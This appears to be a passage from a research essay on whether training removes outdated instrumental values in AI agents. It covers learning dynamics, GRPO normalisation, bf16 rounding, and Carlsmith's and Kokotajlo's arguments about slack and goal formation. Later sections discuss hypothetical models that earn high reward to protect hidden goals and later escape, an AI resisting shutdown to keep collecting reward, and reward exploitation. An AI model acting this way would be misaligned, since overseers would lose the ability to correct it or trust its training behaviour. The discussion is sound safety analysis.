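The parameter's valuation then stays about 1/(ηh) steps out of date for as long as the target keeps moving. With η = 0.01, that is 100 steps at curvature 1 and 10,000 steps at curvature 0.01. The error starts to shrink once the target stops.

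Developers may also penalise the agent for departing from an earlier version of itself. In the one-parameter model, let δ₀ be the error of the old version and add a penalty of ½λ(δ − δ₀)² to the loss. The total is lowest when the agent keeps a share of the old error equal to

λ/(h + λ)

With λ = 0.1 and h = 0.01, 91 percent of the error remains, and training for longer doesn't reduce it. The share is again the same for large and small errors.

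Finally, training estimates the gradient from a limited sample of experience, so each step is noisy. If this noise has variance σ², the parameter ends up scattered around its best value with a variance of about ησ²/(2h). *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes this final distribution as Gaussian if the loss is close to quadratic near that value. Noise can make a valuation wrong, but it doesn't preserve the old one, because the average error still shrinks by the fraction ηh per step and the parameter is as likely to end up too high as too low.

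These formulas give the following results with η = 0.01 and σ = 1:

| Curvature h | Error left after 10,000 steps | Eventual lag if the target moves 0.0001 per step | Error kept by a penalty of 0.1 | Typical scatter from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% | 0.01 | 9% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 1 | 91% | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 100 | 99.9% | 7.1 |

Developers can't remove both lag and noise by tuning the learning rate η. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) covers a more general setting than the one-parameter model and bounds the squared error by a noise term that grows with η plus a lag term proportional to 1/η². *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) finds the same trade-off for a related problem. In the one-parameter model, with a curvature of 1 and a target that moves by 0.0001 per step, the best learning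 rate is about 0.0034, which still leaves a typical error of 0.05.

### How a penalty works on a language model

For language models, the penalty usually applies to behaviour rather than to the parameters. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objective as the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's.

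This penalty is averaged over the same prompts as the reward, so a situation's rarity reduces both in the same proportion and doesn't affect the share of the error that finally remains. A penalty on changes to the parameters would apply in full at every step, so it would preserve more of the error in rare situations. With λ = 0.1, h = 1 and a situation that makes up 1 percent of training, it would preserve 91 percent of the error, compared with 9 percent under the averaged penalty.

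For a choice between separate options, the KL penalty does protect errors that lose little reward. Zhu and colleagues use the result that the best penalised policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(R/β), where R is its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model chooses an outdated option 99 percent of the time and β is 0.01. If the other option's reward is 0.01 higher, the new model still chooses the outdated one 97 percent of the time. If it is 0.1 higher, that falls to about 0.4 percent. The two options become equally likely when the difference in reward is about 0.046, so the penalty works much like a soft correction threshold.

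Not all developers use such a penalty. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) follows other recent work in leaving it out. Zhu and colleagues point out that clipping the change in an answer's probability, another common technique, still keeps the model from moving far in a single step. But clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, which is also updated during training, so it can slow the correction of an old error without permanently tying the model to the old value.

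### Why confident agents learn slowly

An agent that has almost stopped choosing an action rarely finds out what the action pays. Suppose that it has two actions and chooses the better one with probability π. If the difference in reward is Δ, the gradient that favours the better action is

π(1 − π)Δ

When an agent chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by Δ, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of choosing the better one, the gradient of expected reward is Δ/4 at even odds. It is only about Δ/100 when the agent chooses the better action 1 percent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a reward difference of 0.1, an agent that starts with a 10 percent chance of choosing the better action needs about 13,000 steps to reach even odds. It needs about 108,000 steps from 1 percent and about 10 million from 0.01 percent.

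When the options are separate, the size of the loss affects how long an error lasts, which it doesn't in the smooth case. Δ multiplies the gradient, so an action that loses half as much reward takes twice as long to unlearn, although training never stops correcting it.

A third action can slow learning further. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, give an example with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, in which the agent initially chooses these actions with probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 percent. The agent tries the second-best action five times as often as the best one, so at first the second-best action's score rises more than four times as fast. Ordinary training draws the agent towards a suboptimal action and needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. An agent can therefore spend most of its training on the second-best action, which loses only a tenth of the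 available reward.

Delays can be much longer. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a simulated agent with a bad starting point spent about 8 million iterations near a suboptimal policy. Entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied, made learning significantly faster. Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to actions that are both better than average and rarely chosen. For one version of their method, they prove that the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the best action.

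Language models usually aren't this certain about whole answers, but they can get stuck in a similar way. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gradient for a prompt becomes tiny if the answers the model is likely to give all earn about the same reward, even if that reward is poor. For example, a model might word its answers in many ways while every likely answer reflects the same outdated valuation.

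In experiments with two older models, GPT-2 and T5-base, Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of seven datasets. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the rewards for its own attempts, barely improved the rewards on these prompts. Showing the model good answers first, so that it didn't have to find them itself, helped a lot. On some datasets, reinforcement learning that followed examples for 1 percent of the prompts reached 96 percent of the reward achieved with examples for all of them.

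### When training magnifies small differences

Some current training methods rescale rewards, which can make a small error affect training as much as a large one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Miahi and Belilovsky call the dominant algorithm for training reasoning models, has the model give several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

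*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates the advantages for eight answers, of which seven earn the same reward and one earns slightly more. The better answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. They would get the same advantages if one answer were completely right and seven completely wrong. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference in reward.

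In the choice between two actions, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(π(1 − π)) × Δ. Dividing the gradient by it leaves √(π(1 − π)), which no longer contains Δ. For an undecided agent with a large group of answers, the results are:

| Difference in reward | Training pressure without division | Training pressure with division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.5 |

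If an outdated preference lowers the reward by 0.001 and nothing else in the group differs, GRPO corrects it as fast as one that lowers the reward by 1. This is almost the opposite of near-rationality. But GRPO responds just as strongly to other small differences in reward, including those caused by noise or flaws in the scoring.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how damaging this can be. The agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. They earned 10 for success, plus a small bonus based on how well they predicted their next observation. The bonus could change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1. But when every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was one of the few things that still differed between attempts, and the division magnified those differences. The agents ended up in states where they predicted almost perfectly but almost never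 completed the task.

Reducing the bonus didn't help. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate fell to 1 percent or less each time. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of agents without the bonus. This is good evidence that the division caused the collapse, at least for these models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Similar problems arise in other kinds of training. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to generate images exploited tiny differences in score, which raised their scores but made their pictures oversaturated or unnaturally dark. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of a language model's answers when the rewards were noisy and close together. It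 also reports that the division makes little difference when rewards are sparse and noise-free.

The division can also be useful. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that it adapts the step size to the local curvature, and they prove that this can speed up learning under mild conditions. In their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, however, they found no statistically significant difference between ways of normalising.

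An error gets the full magnification only if the answers in its group otherwise earn equal rewards. Suppose that half the answers earn 1 for success and half earn 0, and that an outdated habit lowers an answer's reward by 0.001. The standard deviation is then about 0.5, so the habit changes the answer's advantage by only about 0.002, and the difference between success and failure dominates the update.

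Right-or-wrong rewards also make small losses harder to detect. A habit that makes an agent fail one attempt in 100 reduces one reward to zero and leaves the other 99 unchanged, rather than lowering each by 0.01. In groups of eight, about 92 percent of groups contain no failure, and a group with identical rewards gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Most of the remaining groups contain one failure, which gets an advantage of −2.47, so training corrects the habit infrequently but strongly.

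Such empty groups are common enough to affect training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counts how often prompts contributed to training in runs with groups of eight. Easy prompts contributed in an average of 5.26 steps per run, learnable prompts in 3.13, and seemingly unlearnable prompts in 2.14. The hardest prompts received less training mainly because their groups so often contained eight identical rewards. When the rewards did differ, the division gave these prompts slightly more weight than easy ones.

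### Updates too small to store

Low-precision arithmetic is closer to the firm's correction threshold because it can block small changes altogether. To save memory and time, developers often store parameters in bf16, a format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. If an update is too small to move the parameter to the next number the format can represent, rounding returns the parameter to its old value. For a parameter of size |w|, updates smaller than |w|/512 always disappear, and updates of up to |w|/256 disappear for some parameters.

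Many training systems avoid losing these updates by keeping a second, more precise copy of the parameters in a format called fp32. Small updates accumulate in this copy until they are large enough to change the rounded version, so rounding delays the correction but doesn't prevent it. For example, a parameter of 0.016 has to change by about 0.00006 before its rounded version changes, which takes about 60 updates of 0.000001 in the same direction.

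Miahi and Belilovsky found that in five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99 percent of the gradients at each step were nonzero, yet about 99 percent of the rounded parameters did not change. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, found that only 0.4 to 0.5 percent of the rounded parameters changed per step in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model that generated answers for training lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the higher-precision copy.

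This delay can affect what the model learns. Gao and Gao replaced ordinary rounding with random rounding, which gives the right value on average, and also computed the training loss on the rounded copy. Final accuracy on logic puzzles averaged 57 percent, compared with 33 percent under ordinary rounding. The results varied a lot between runs, and on one other task the delay improved performance. Gao and Gao tested models of at most 4 billion parameters with a single training program, so the effect could differ in larger systems.

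Without the precise copy, the system loses small updates for good. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Nine of twelve openly available training programs had a default or documented setting that stored the trainable parameters in bf16 without a precise copy. In Singh's own runs without the copy, rounding erased at least 79 percent of the updates to these parameters at every step that Singh checked. The models learned from demonstrations of object-moving tasks, and then attempted the tasks themselves:

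| Model | Learning rate | Success without the precise copy | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | default | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | one tenth of default | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | default | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | one tenth of default | 5.1% | 80.9% |

Lower learning rates make the updates smaller, so rounding erases more of them. The models at the lower rates were undertrained even with the precise copy. SmolVLA's gap at the default rate shrank to 4.2 points when the robot revised its plan more often. The problem was hard to detect from the training loss, which kept falling in the runs without the copy, including those that ended with a success rate of about 5 percent.

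In the one-parameter model, if the parameter is rounded after each step and no more precise copy is kept, training stops once the step ηhδ falls below about |w|/512. For a parameter of size 1 with η = 0.01 and h = 1, errors of up to about 0.2 would remain permanently. This resembles the firm's threshold, but it arises because the step is too small to change the rounded value, not because gains are compared with costs. Lower curvature makes the steps smaller, so even a large error can remain.

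Most of these training systems also use the Adam optimiser, which weakens the resemblance further. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so its steps are often close to η whether the gradient is large or small. Whether rounding erases such a step depends mainly on the size of η relative to the parameter. Singh calculates that an update of 0.00001 cannot change 88 percent of the parameters in the part of SmolVLA that chooses the robot's actions. Rounding would block such an update even if the error behind it caused a large loss.

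### Do unchanged parameters preserve old values?

Reinforcement learning leaves many of a language model's parameters unchanged over a whole run. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) first drew attention to this, and Miahi and Belilovsky cite its finding that only 5 to 30 percent of parameters change. Zhu and colleagues compared published models with the versions those models were trained from, and found that reinforcement learning had left 36 to 92 percent of the parameters unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for training on example answers.

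Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding makes this pattern more visible but doesn't fully explain it. Different runs from the same starting model tend to change the same parameters, even when the training data and algorithms differ. When the researchers scrambled the internal arrangement of certain layers without changing what the model did, the overlap between runs in those layers fell to chance level. The starting model seems to influence which parameters training changes. Miahi and Belilovsky give rounding and low learning rates a larger role, and both papers cite evidence that most of the sparsity disappears when developers store the parameters in fp32.

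An unchanged parameter is weak evidence that an old value has survived. A model's behaviour depends on many parameters together, so changing a few of them can alter a preference while most stay the same. A preference might also survive large changes to the parameters if those changes affect other behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues also find that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the directions in which the starting model is most sensitive to change. They describe this as favouring low curvature, where curvature means how sharply a change disrupts the existing model, and they estimate it indirectly from the structure of the model's parameters. This sensitivity resembles λ rather than h in the penalty formula, so the finding does not contradict the idea that low curvature protects errors. Training moves the model furthest in directions that the new reward strongly favours and that disturb the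 old model little.

### What the one-parameter model leaves out

Adam also reduces how much low curvature slows the correction of an error. If the curvature h is 0.0001 and the error is 1, the gradient is 0.0001. With a learning rate of 0.001, ordinary gradient descent would need about 7 million steps to halve this error. Without noise, Adam moves the parameter by about 0.001 per step and halves the error in about 500 steps.

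Noise makes Adam correct small errors much more slowly. If the gradient typically fluctuates by 0.01 from step to step, Adam divides it by roughly 0.01 instead of 0.0001. Its average step in the right direction is then only a hundredth as large, and the error takes about 69,000 steps to halve. Errors in rare situations are also corrected slowly when those situations share a parameter with common ones, because the common ones determine most of the gradient's typical size. Razin and colleagues found that Adam did not solve their problem, because it rescales the combined gradient, and prompts that contribute very little to that gradient still have little influence.

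Many optimisers also use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. This can help when the best value is fixed, but *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) argues that it can hurt performance when the best value moves.

The most important omission is that a real network uses the same parameters in many situations. Suppose one parameter affects both a common situation, which makes up 99 percent of training, and a rare one, which makes up the other 1 percent. The loss has a curvature of 1 in both. If the same value is best in both, training in the common situation also corrects the rare one, and the error halves in 69 steps rather than the 6,900 it would take from the rare situation alone.

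If the best value of a parameter differs between a common situation and a rare one, the common situation can keep the rare error in place. Suppose the best value is 0 in the common situation and 1 in the rare one, and the average loss is lowest at 0.01. The parameter then stays at 0.01, and 99 percent of the error in the rare situation remains no matter how long training lasts. The common situation has the same effect as a penalty for leaving the old value. Mei and Osband found a related limit to their own method, which can stop short of the best policy when situations share parameters but require different changes.

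A larger network may be able to use different parameters for the two situations. Until it does, correcting the old value would make the agent worse at something it does far more often, much as replacing an early gene in Ngo's example would break the later genes that depend on it.

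## Would training remove an outdated instrumental value before it matters?

Training puts pressure on an outdated value that loses a little reward, and the pressure continues for as long as training lasts. Whether training removes the value in time depends on how strong that pressure is and on when the value starts to do real damage. Writers on AI risk have mostly discussed this as part of the broader question of what goals a trained model will end up with. Many of their arguments depend on how strongly training responds to small differences in reward.

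### How much slack does training leave?

In *On "slack" in training* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how much room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. If a model earns less reward than its abilities allow, that is a strong reason to think training won't produce it when there is little slack, but a weak one when there is a lot. More slack also makes it harder to predict what training will produce. He compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high slack to one where people drink martinis at lunch and only have to make money now and then.

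One of Carlsmith's examples is an instrumental value, a general drive of curiosity that a model might acquire if developers train it to help people with science. Curiosity is useful in science, but following it will sometimes lead the model away from what helps people most. Carlsmith thinks training is fairly unlikely to produce such a drive if slack is low. He adds that evolution seems to have left humans plenty of slack so far, since they could be doing much more to pass on their genes.

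Carlsmith admits that he can't make the idea much more precise, and that thinking in these terms may turn out to be misleading. The one-parameter model of gradient descent supports both the idea and the doubt. In that model, slack could mean the largest loss that can survive a training run. If the original error is δ₀, the learning rate is η and training lasts T steps, the surviving loss is at most about

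0.09 × δ₀²/(ηT)

whatever the curvature. Ten times as much training leaves a tenth of the slack, which fits Carlsmith's suggestion that developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

But this limit applies to the loss, not the error. A large error at low curvature can reduce reward as little as a small error at high curvature, but training removes the large error far more slowly. So even if we could measure how much slack a training run had, we wouldn't know which outdated values it had left in place.

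Carlsmith guesses that pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows, though he calls this guess naive. He gives no reason, but one could be that pre-training provides more feedback. It corrects the model's prediction of every word, while reinforcement learning may give a single score to a long attempt. If he is right, there is more slack in the stage that teaches an agent how to go about its tasks, and therefore which means are worth pursuing.

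### A goal that training never contradicts

Even with low slack, a model can still end up with an unintended goal. In another of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things in its training environments. A model that wants any gold things earns exactly as much reward as one that wants gold coins, so training could produce either, however hard it pushes for maximum reward. Low slack makes training less likely to produce models that collect fewer coins, for instance because they sometimes chase red objects or spend too long thinking.

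Wanting the wrong thing causes no loss here, rather than a second-order loss, because gold objects other than coins never appear in training. Training would therefore never halve this error, however long it ran.

Carlsmith describes a remedy he calls "mundane adversarial training", which widens the range of training inputs. If developers put a gold cupcake within easier reach than a gold coin, a model that wants gold in general goes for the cupcake and earns less reward. Even if only one environment in 1,000 included cupcakes, the error would halve in about 69,000 steps, given a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. However, this works only if someone thinks to include cupcakes.

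### Does training keep pulling an agent towards reward?

If developers do vary the tasks a great deal, there is a simple argument that no outdated value can last. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a version of it in *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) for Agent-3, an imaginary future system that automates AI research. He argues that if Agent-3 is trying to do anything other than earn reward, in some circumstances it will score lower than it would if it cared only about reward, and training will then modify it to focus more on reward.

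This argument is stronger when tasks are more varied and their limits are tighter. Suppose an agent spends five minutes collecting spare resources before each task. If every task leaves it an hour to spare, the habit does no harm. If some tasks leave it only three minutes, it fails those. The more kinds of task the agent meets, the more likely it is that one will penalise a given habit, and the tasks with the tightest limits penalise every distraction. On this view, a stored value is safe from correction only until the agent meets a task in which acting on that value lowers its reward. An agent that pursued the reward itself, or exactly what the reward measures, would never need correcting.

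The main reply is that training changes an agent based only on the attempts it makes. If the agent always collects resources first, no attempt shows that skipping this habit would bring more reward. An agent that skips it once in 10,000 attempts, on average, has a 37 percent chance of never skipping it in 10,000 attempts. Until the agent skips it, the habit can become more wasteful without any increase in the pressure to drop it.

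This reply is weaker for very capable agents. To become capable, an agent has to try unfamiliar methods, and some of those attempts will reveal how much reward it loses by keeping its old habits. But a capable agent might work out what earns reward and do it without wanting the reward. It would then behave in training just like an agent that did want the reward, so training would put no pressure on what it wants.

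Kokotajlo also lists the objection that humans and human organisations don't usually end up pursuing their own reward signal, with drug addicts the closest example he can think of. Another is that the scoring might be accurate enough that following the developers' written rules never conflicts with earning reward. He says he and his co-workers are extremely uncertain about which goals training would produce.

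Much of the dispute is about how varied training is and how widely agents explore. The argument for constant correction is convincing for a habit that loses reward in tasks the agent often meets and sometimes handles differently. It is weak for a value that training seldom tests, especially because second-order losses keep the penalty small even when training does test it.

### When a means becomes an end

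An agent can correct an outdated valuation more easily if it still values the thing only as a means, because it can change its mind when it learns that the means no longer works. Kokotajlo considers the possibility that Agent-3 comes to want things like knowledge, power and resources for their own sake. These are useful in so many settings that an agent that pursued them would often score well. It would then keep pursuing them in new settings, even where this no longer raised its reward.

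In favour of this possibility, he notes that many such goals would lead to high reward during training, and that AI experiments and human evolution and learning provide some evidence for them. Against it, he points out that the developers' intended goals would also lead to high reward, so it's unclear why training would produce the substitutes instead. He also says an agent might pursue different goals in different contexts, in which case training could correct it thoroughly in common contexts but hardly at all in rare ones.

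Carlsmith is sceptical that training would turn such drives into ambitious long-term goals, and he considers this step one of the weaker parts of the usual story about deceptive models. Collecting resources during an episode (one stretch of activity that training scores) may raise the score for that episode, but this doesn't mean that training rewards the model for wanting resources afterwards. Training doesn't penalise wanting them afterwards either, unless developers build episodes in which that desire shows.

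Marklund and colleagues describe a more direct route, in which the agent is rewarded for the means itself. Developers often reward progress towards a goal because an agent learns faster that way. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination. The agent learned to circle the destination at varying distances and never arrived. Some methods, including one from 1999, reward progress without changing which behaviour is best overall.

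Such rewards could also produce stale valuations, although Marklund and colleagues don't discuss this. Suppose developers reward an agent for intermediate steps early in training and later reward it only for finished tasks. The agent learned to value those steps, which was right under the old reward but is now somewhat wrong. If an unnecessary step wastes only a little time, training on the new reward will remove that valuation slowly.

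They also suggest a new reason why an AI system might resist being switched off. The familiar reason is that staying on helps achieve almost any goal. In their version, people want the system to shut down, but the reward function it learned from them also rewards steps towards shutting down. The system can then get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps than by shutting down.

### Can a model's goals stop changing?

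Another debate concerns models that know that developers are training them. Such a model might earn high reward to protect its goals, expecting that training will then not change them. Carlsmith uses the term "crystallization hypothesis" for the claim that once a model starts doing this, its goals basically stop changing. He cites the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger as having argued for something like it.

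In this argument, the model has a slot that holds its goal and an engine that works out how to achieve goals. Once the model is trying to earn reward, even as a means to something else, the engine is already directed at reward as well as it can be, and a different goal could only direct it worse. Training therefore improves the engine without changing the goal. In a looser version of the hypothesis, the goals keep changing, but much less than they otherwise would.

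Even if this is right, it protects only the model's final goals from training. An estimate that spare resources are worth five minutes' work is part of how the model pursues its goals, so training would keep improving it. An outdated instrumental value would be protected only if the model had already come to want the thing for its own sake.

Carlsmith objects with a thought experiment in which a trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars to stack bricks in the desert for a million years. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking than expected and weaken whatever led to worse. If goals crystallise, an altruist who stacks as well as possible will emerge with the same values and great skill at stacking. Carlsmith thinks it more plausible that the altruist would come to love good stacking and feel revulsion at badly placed bricks.

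Carlsmith makes the same point with an animal rights activist who works at a factory farm for decades to donate the wages, with a similar machine attached. The activist would probably become less sensitive to the animals nearby, and might or might not still donate at the end. In both cases, the person's habits of attention and taste contribute to both their skill and their values, so the machine can't easily improve the skill without changing the values. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how much would change, but his intuition is that with little slack, goals that keep changing will probably change a lot, until they reach some form that earns the maximum reward. With more slack, he can imagine the changes being fairly minor.

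The researcher Katja Grace raised a different problem, which Carlsmith reports. Suppose a model earns high reward because it hopes to escape later and make paperclips. A model that hoped to make staples would behave the same way during training and earn the same reward. Training could therefore turn the first model into the second, since the content of the goal is free to "float around" once it makes no difference to performance. Mikhail Samin titled a March 2025 post *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*.

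In the one-parameter model, whether an irrelevant goal drifts depends on what else its parameters do. If they affect nothing the agent does in training, their gradient is exactly zero, without even noise, and the old goal stays as it was. If they also affect other behaviour, training on that behaviour moves them, and nothing in training restores the old goal. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If each step removes a thousandth of one percent, 37 percent of an unused parameter's original value remains after 100,000 steps. Likewise, an unused instrumental value may not survive training, even though its irrelevance to reward means that training doesn't correct it.

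### A limited time for correction

If a model might start protecting its goals, the order of events matters. Carlsmith describes a period when a model has formed a goal but doesn't yet understand its situation well enough to hide the goal. During this period, developers can set up episodes that penalise pursuing curiosity or power. The model has no reason to hold back, so it pursues them openly and training modifies the model.

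Outdated values with second-order losses are the most likely to survive until they matter. Suppose training runs for 50,000 steps before such a value matters, and the value affects a situation that comes up once every 10,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, training removes only about 5 percent of the error in the value. If developers make the situation come up once every 100 steps, training removes more than 99 percent over the same period.

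Developers have to know which situation to add, though, and Carlsmith thinks it may be too hard to anticipate every goal that needs testing. They may also not know when a model begins to understand its situation. A model that has learned from huge amounts of text may be close to that point before reinforcement learning starts. Some goals might form only later, when the model reflects on what it wants.

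Carlsmith also considers the possibility that the order doesn't matter. If training strongly favours one kind of model and can always find a path to it, enough training will produce that model, whatever goals came first. He sets this aside for the rest of his argument about order. For values that lose very little reward, "enough training" might be far more than anyone carries out. At one encounter per 10,000 steps, removing 99 percent of the error would take about 4.6 million steps.

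### When does an old value start to matter?

A value may start to cause significant losses while training is still going on. Suppose the situation it affects comes up once in 10,000 steps for the first 100,000 steps, and then developers add new tasks that make it come up once in ten steps. With the same learning rate and curvature, about 90 percent of the error is left when the new tasks arrive, and it then halves every 693 steps. Less than 1 percent of the original error remains 5,000 steps after the new tasks arrive, but over half remains if training ends after 500.

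An economic counterpart is Akerlof, Dickens and Perry's argument that many firms ignore inflation when it is low and take it into account as it rises. Both processes respond to a growing loss, but a firm in their model switches all at once when the loss passes its limit, while training speeds up a correction that has already begun.

If an old value matters only in situations absent from training, as with the gold cupcake, there is no such counterpart. A near-rational firm tolerates a small loss, but the agent bears no loss at all during training. It is more like a firm that is wrong about what it could charge in a country where it has never sold anything. The mistake may be large without affecting the firm's accounts.

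Conditions can also change after training ends. In Kokotajlo's scenario, Agent-3 can work on its own for weeks at a time, but only a tiny portion of its training data consists of tasks that long. A liking for spare resources that wastes a minute in a short task could, over several weeks, lead an agent to tie up computers that other people need. In economics, a firm may also keep a price after the conditions it was set under have changed, but the firm can still change the price if the loss becomes large. A model with fixed parameters can't make this kind of correction until developers train it again. They do this fairly often in Kokotajlo's scenario, but further training helps only with the situations it includes.

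The damage can appear suddenly. In the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues, an agent has to pass through an instrumental goal, where it earns −1, to reach a reward of 100 that it can rarely collect. Suppose the agent wrongly values each period at the instrumental goal at 0.5. If its chance of leaving the common state is 1 percent per period, it still behaves perfectly, because it would be tempted to stay at the instrumental goal only if it valued each period there at more than 0.99. It loses no reward in training, so there is nothing for training to correct.

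After training, the chance of leaving the common state falls to half a percent. The large reward is now harder to reach, and the threshold drops to just under 0.5. The agent stops permanently at the instrumental goal and averages −1 per period, when it could have averaged 0.49, even though its error is the same size as before. Marklund and colleagues use the original example to study mistaken rewards, not stale values, and this change of conditions is an extension of it.

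### When the training objective is itself wrong

So far, damage has mostly meant lost reward. If the training objective differs from what the designers want, that gap acts like the distortions in Akerlof and Yellen's model, so an error that loses almost no reward in training could still have a first-order effect on how well the designers' goals are met. This is an inference from the economics.

In a simple example, a single number describes an agent's behaviour. The reward is highest at 0 and falls by the square of the distance from 0. The designers would prefer −5, and their loss is the square of the distance from −5. An agent that maximises the reward perfectly therefore already causes them a loss of 25. An outdated value then shifts the agent's behaviour slightly.

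| Size of the error | Reward lost | Designers' extra loss if the error is away from −5 | Designers' gain if it is towards −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1001 | 0.0999 |

When the error shrinks to a tenth of its size, the lost reward shrinks to a hundredth, but the effect on the designers shrinks only to about a tenth. With an error of 0.1, the designers lose or gain about 1, which is about 100 times what the agent loses in reward. Even if it is a loss, it is small compared with the 25 they were already losing. Designers in this position would gain much more from fixing the training objective than from looking for outdated values.

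The last column shows that an outdated value can also do good. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute, then for longer and longer. The AI's reward comes from choices between transcripts of such sessions, and the AI ends up being rewarded for the short exercises themselves. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the AI might keep repeating the short exercises. Suppose, going beyond their example, that the AI had earlier picked up the human therapists' habit of lengthening the exercises. This habit would be a mistake by the standard of the reward, but it is what cures patients, so training that removed every such mistake would leave them worse off.

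Carlsmith warns against relying on this kind of luck. He has heard people hope that models will turn out honest even though human raters sometimes reward misleading answers. Slack would allow this, but it would also allow many other departures from maximum reward, and he asks why the one that happens should be the one people want. He grants that a policy like "just be honest" might be simpler or more natural than the alternatives. On balance, he leans towards less slack, because developers can then be more confident about what sort of model they will get.

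If errors in the table were equally likely to go in either direction, the designers' gains and losses would nearly cancel on average, leaving only a second-order loss. But all copies of a trained model have the same parameters, and therefore the same error. In Kokotajlo's scenario, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 work at once, and an outdated value would push all of them in the same direction.

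## What happens to earlier-learned goals in experiments?

An agent can keep an old goal through further training because pursuing it loses no reward, because it loses very little, or because the agent is slow to learn. Only the second case would directly parallel the firm that keeps an outdated price. An experimenter can't identify this case without knowing how much reward the old goal loses in the later training, which few experiments on persistence measure.

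### Agents that learn to reach one object, then another

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small neural networks to find objects in mazes. Each maze is an eight-by-eight grid containing an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent sees a picture of the maze, earns 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps. Agents train for 3 million steps, and most then train for another 3 million with a second object as the goal.

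Brown and Young's first analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 on two. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach. Each agent attempted 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs.

They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. If one object scores 400 points more than another, the agent should choose it ten times as often. The scores work only if an agent's preferences are reasonably consistent. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To test for consistency, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the agent's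 more frequent choice 89.73 percent of the time, averaged over 298 agents, including some from a later part of the study. The 108 agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, so there was no guarantee that their preferences would be consistent.

To find out how much an agent values a feature such as blue, Brown and Young averaged its scores for all blue objects. One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in matched agents whose first goal had a different feature.

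When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more than it would have from the second stage of training alone. The shared feature also made it harder for the agent to learn to value the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more but crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but reversing it had no strong effect when they shared none.

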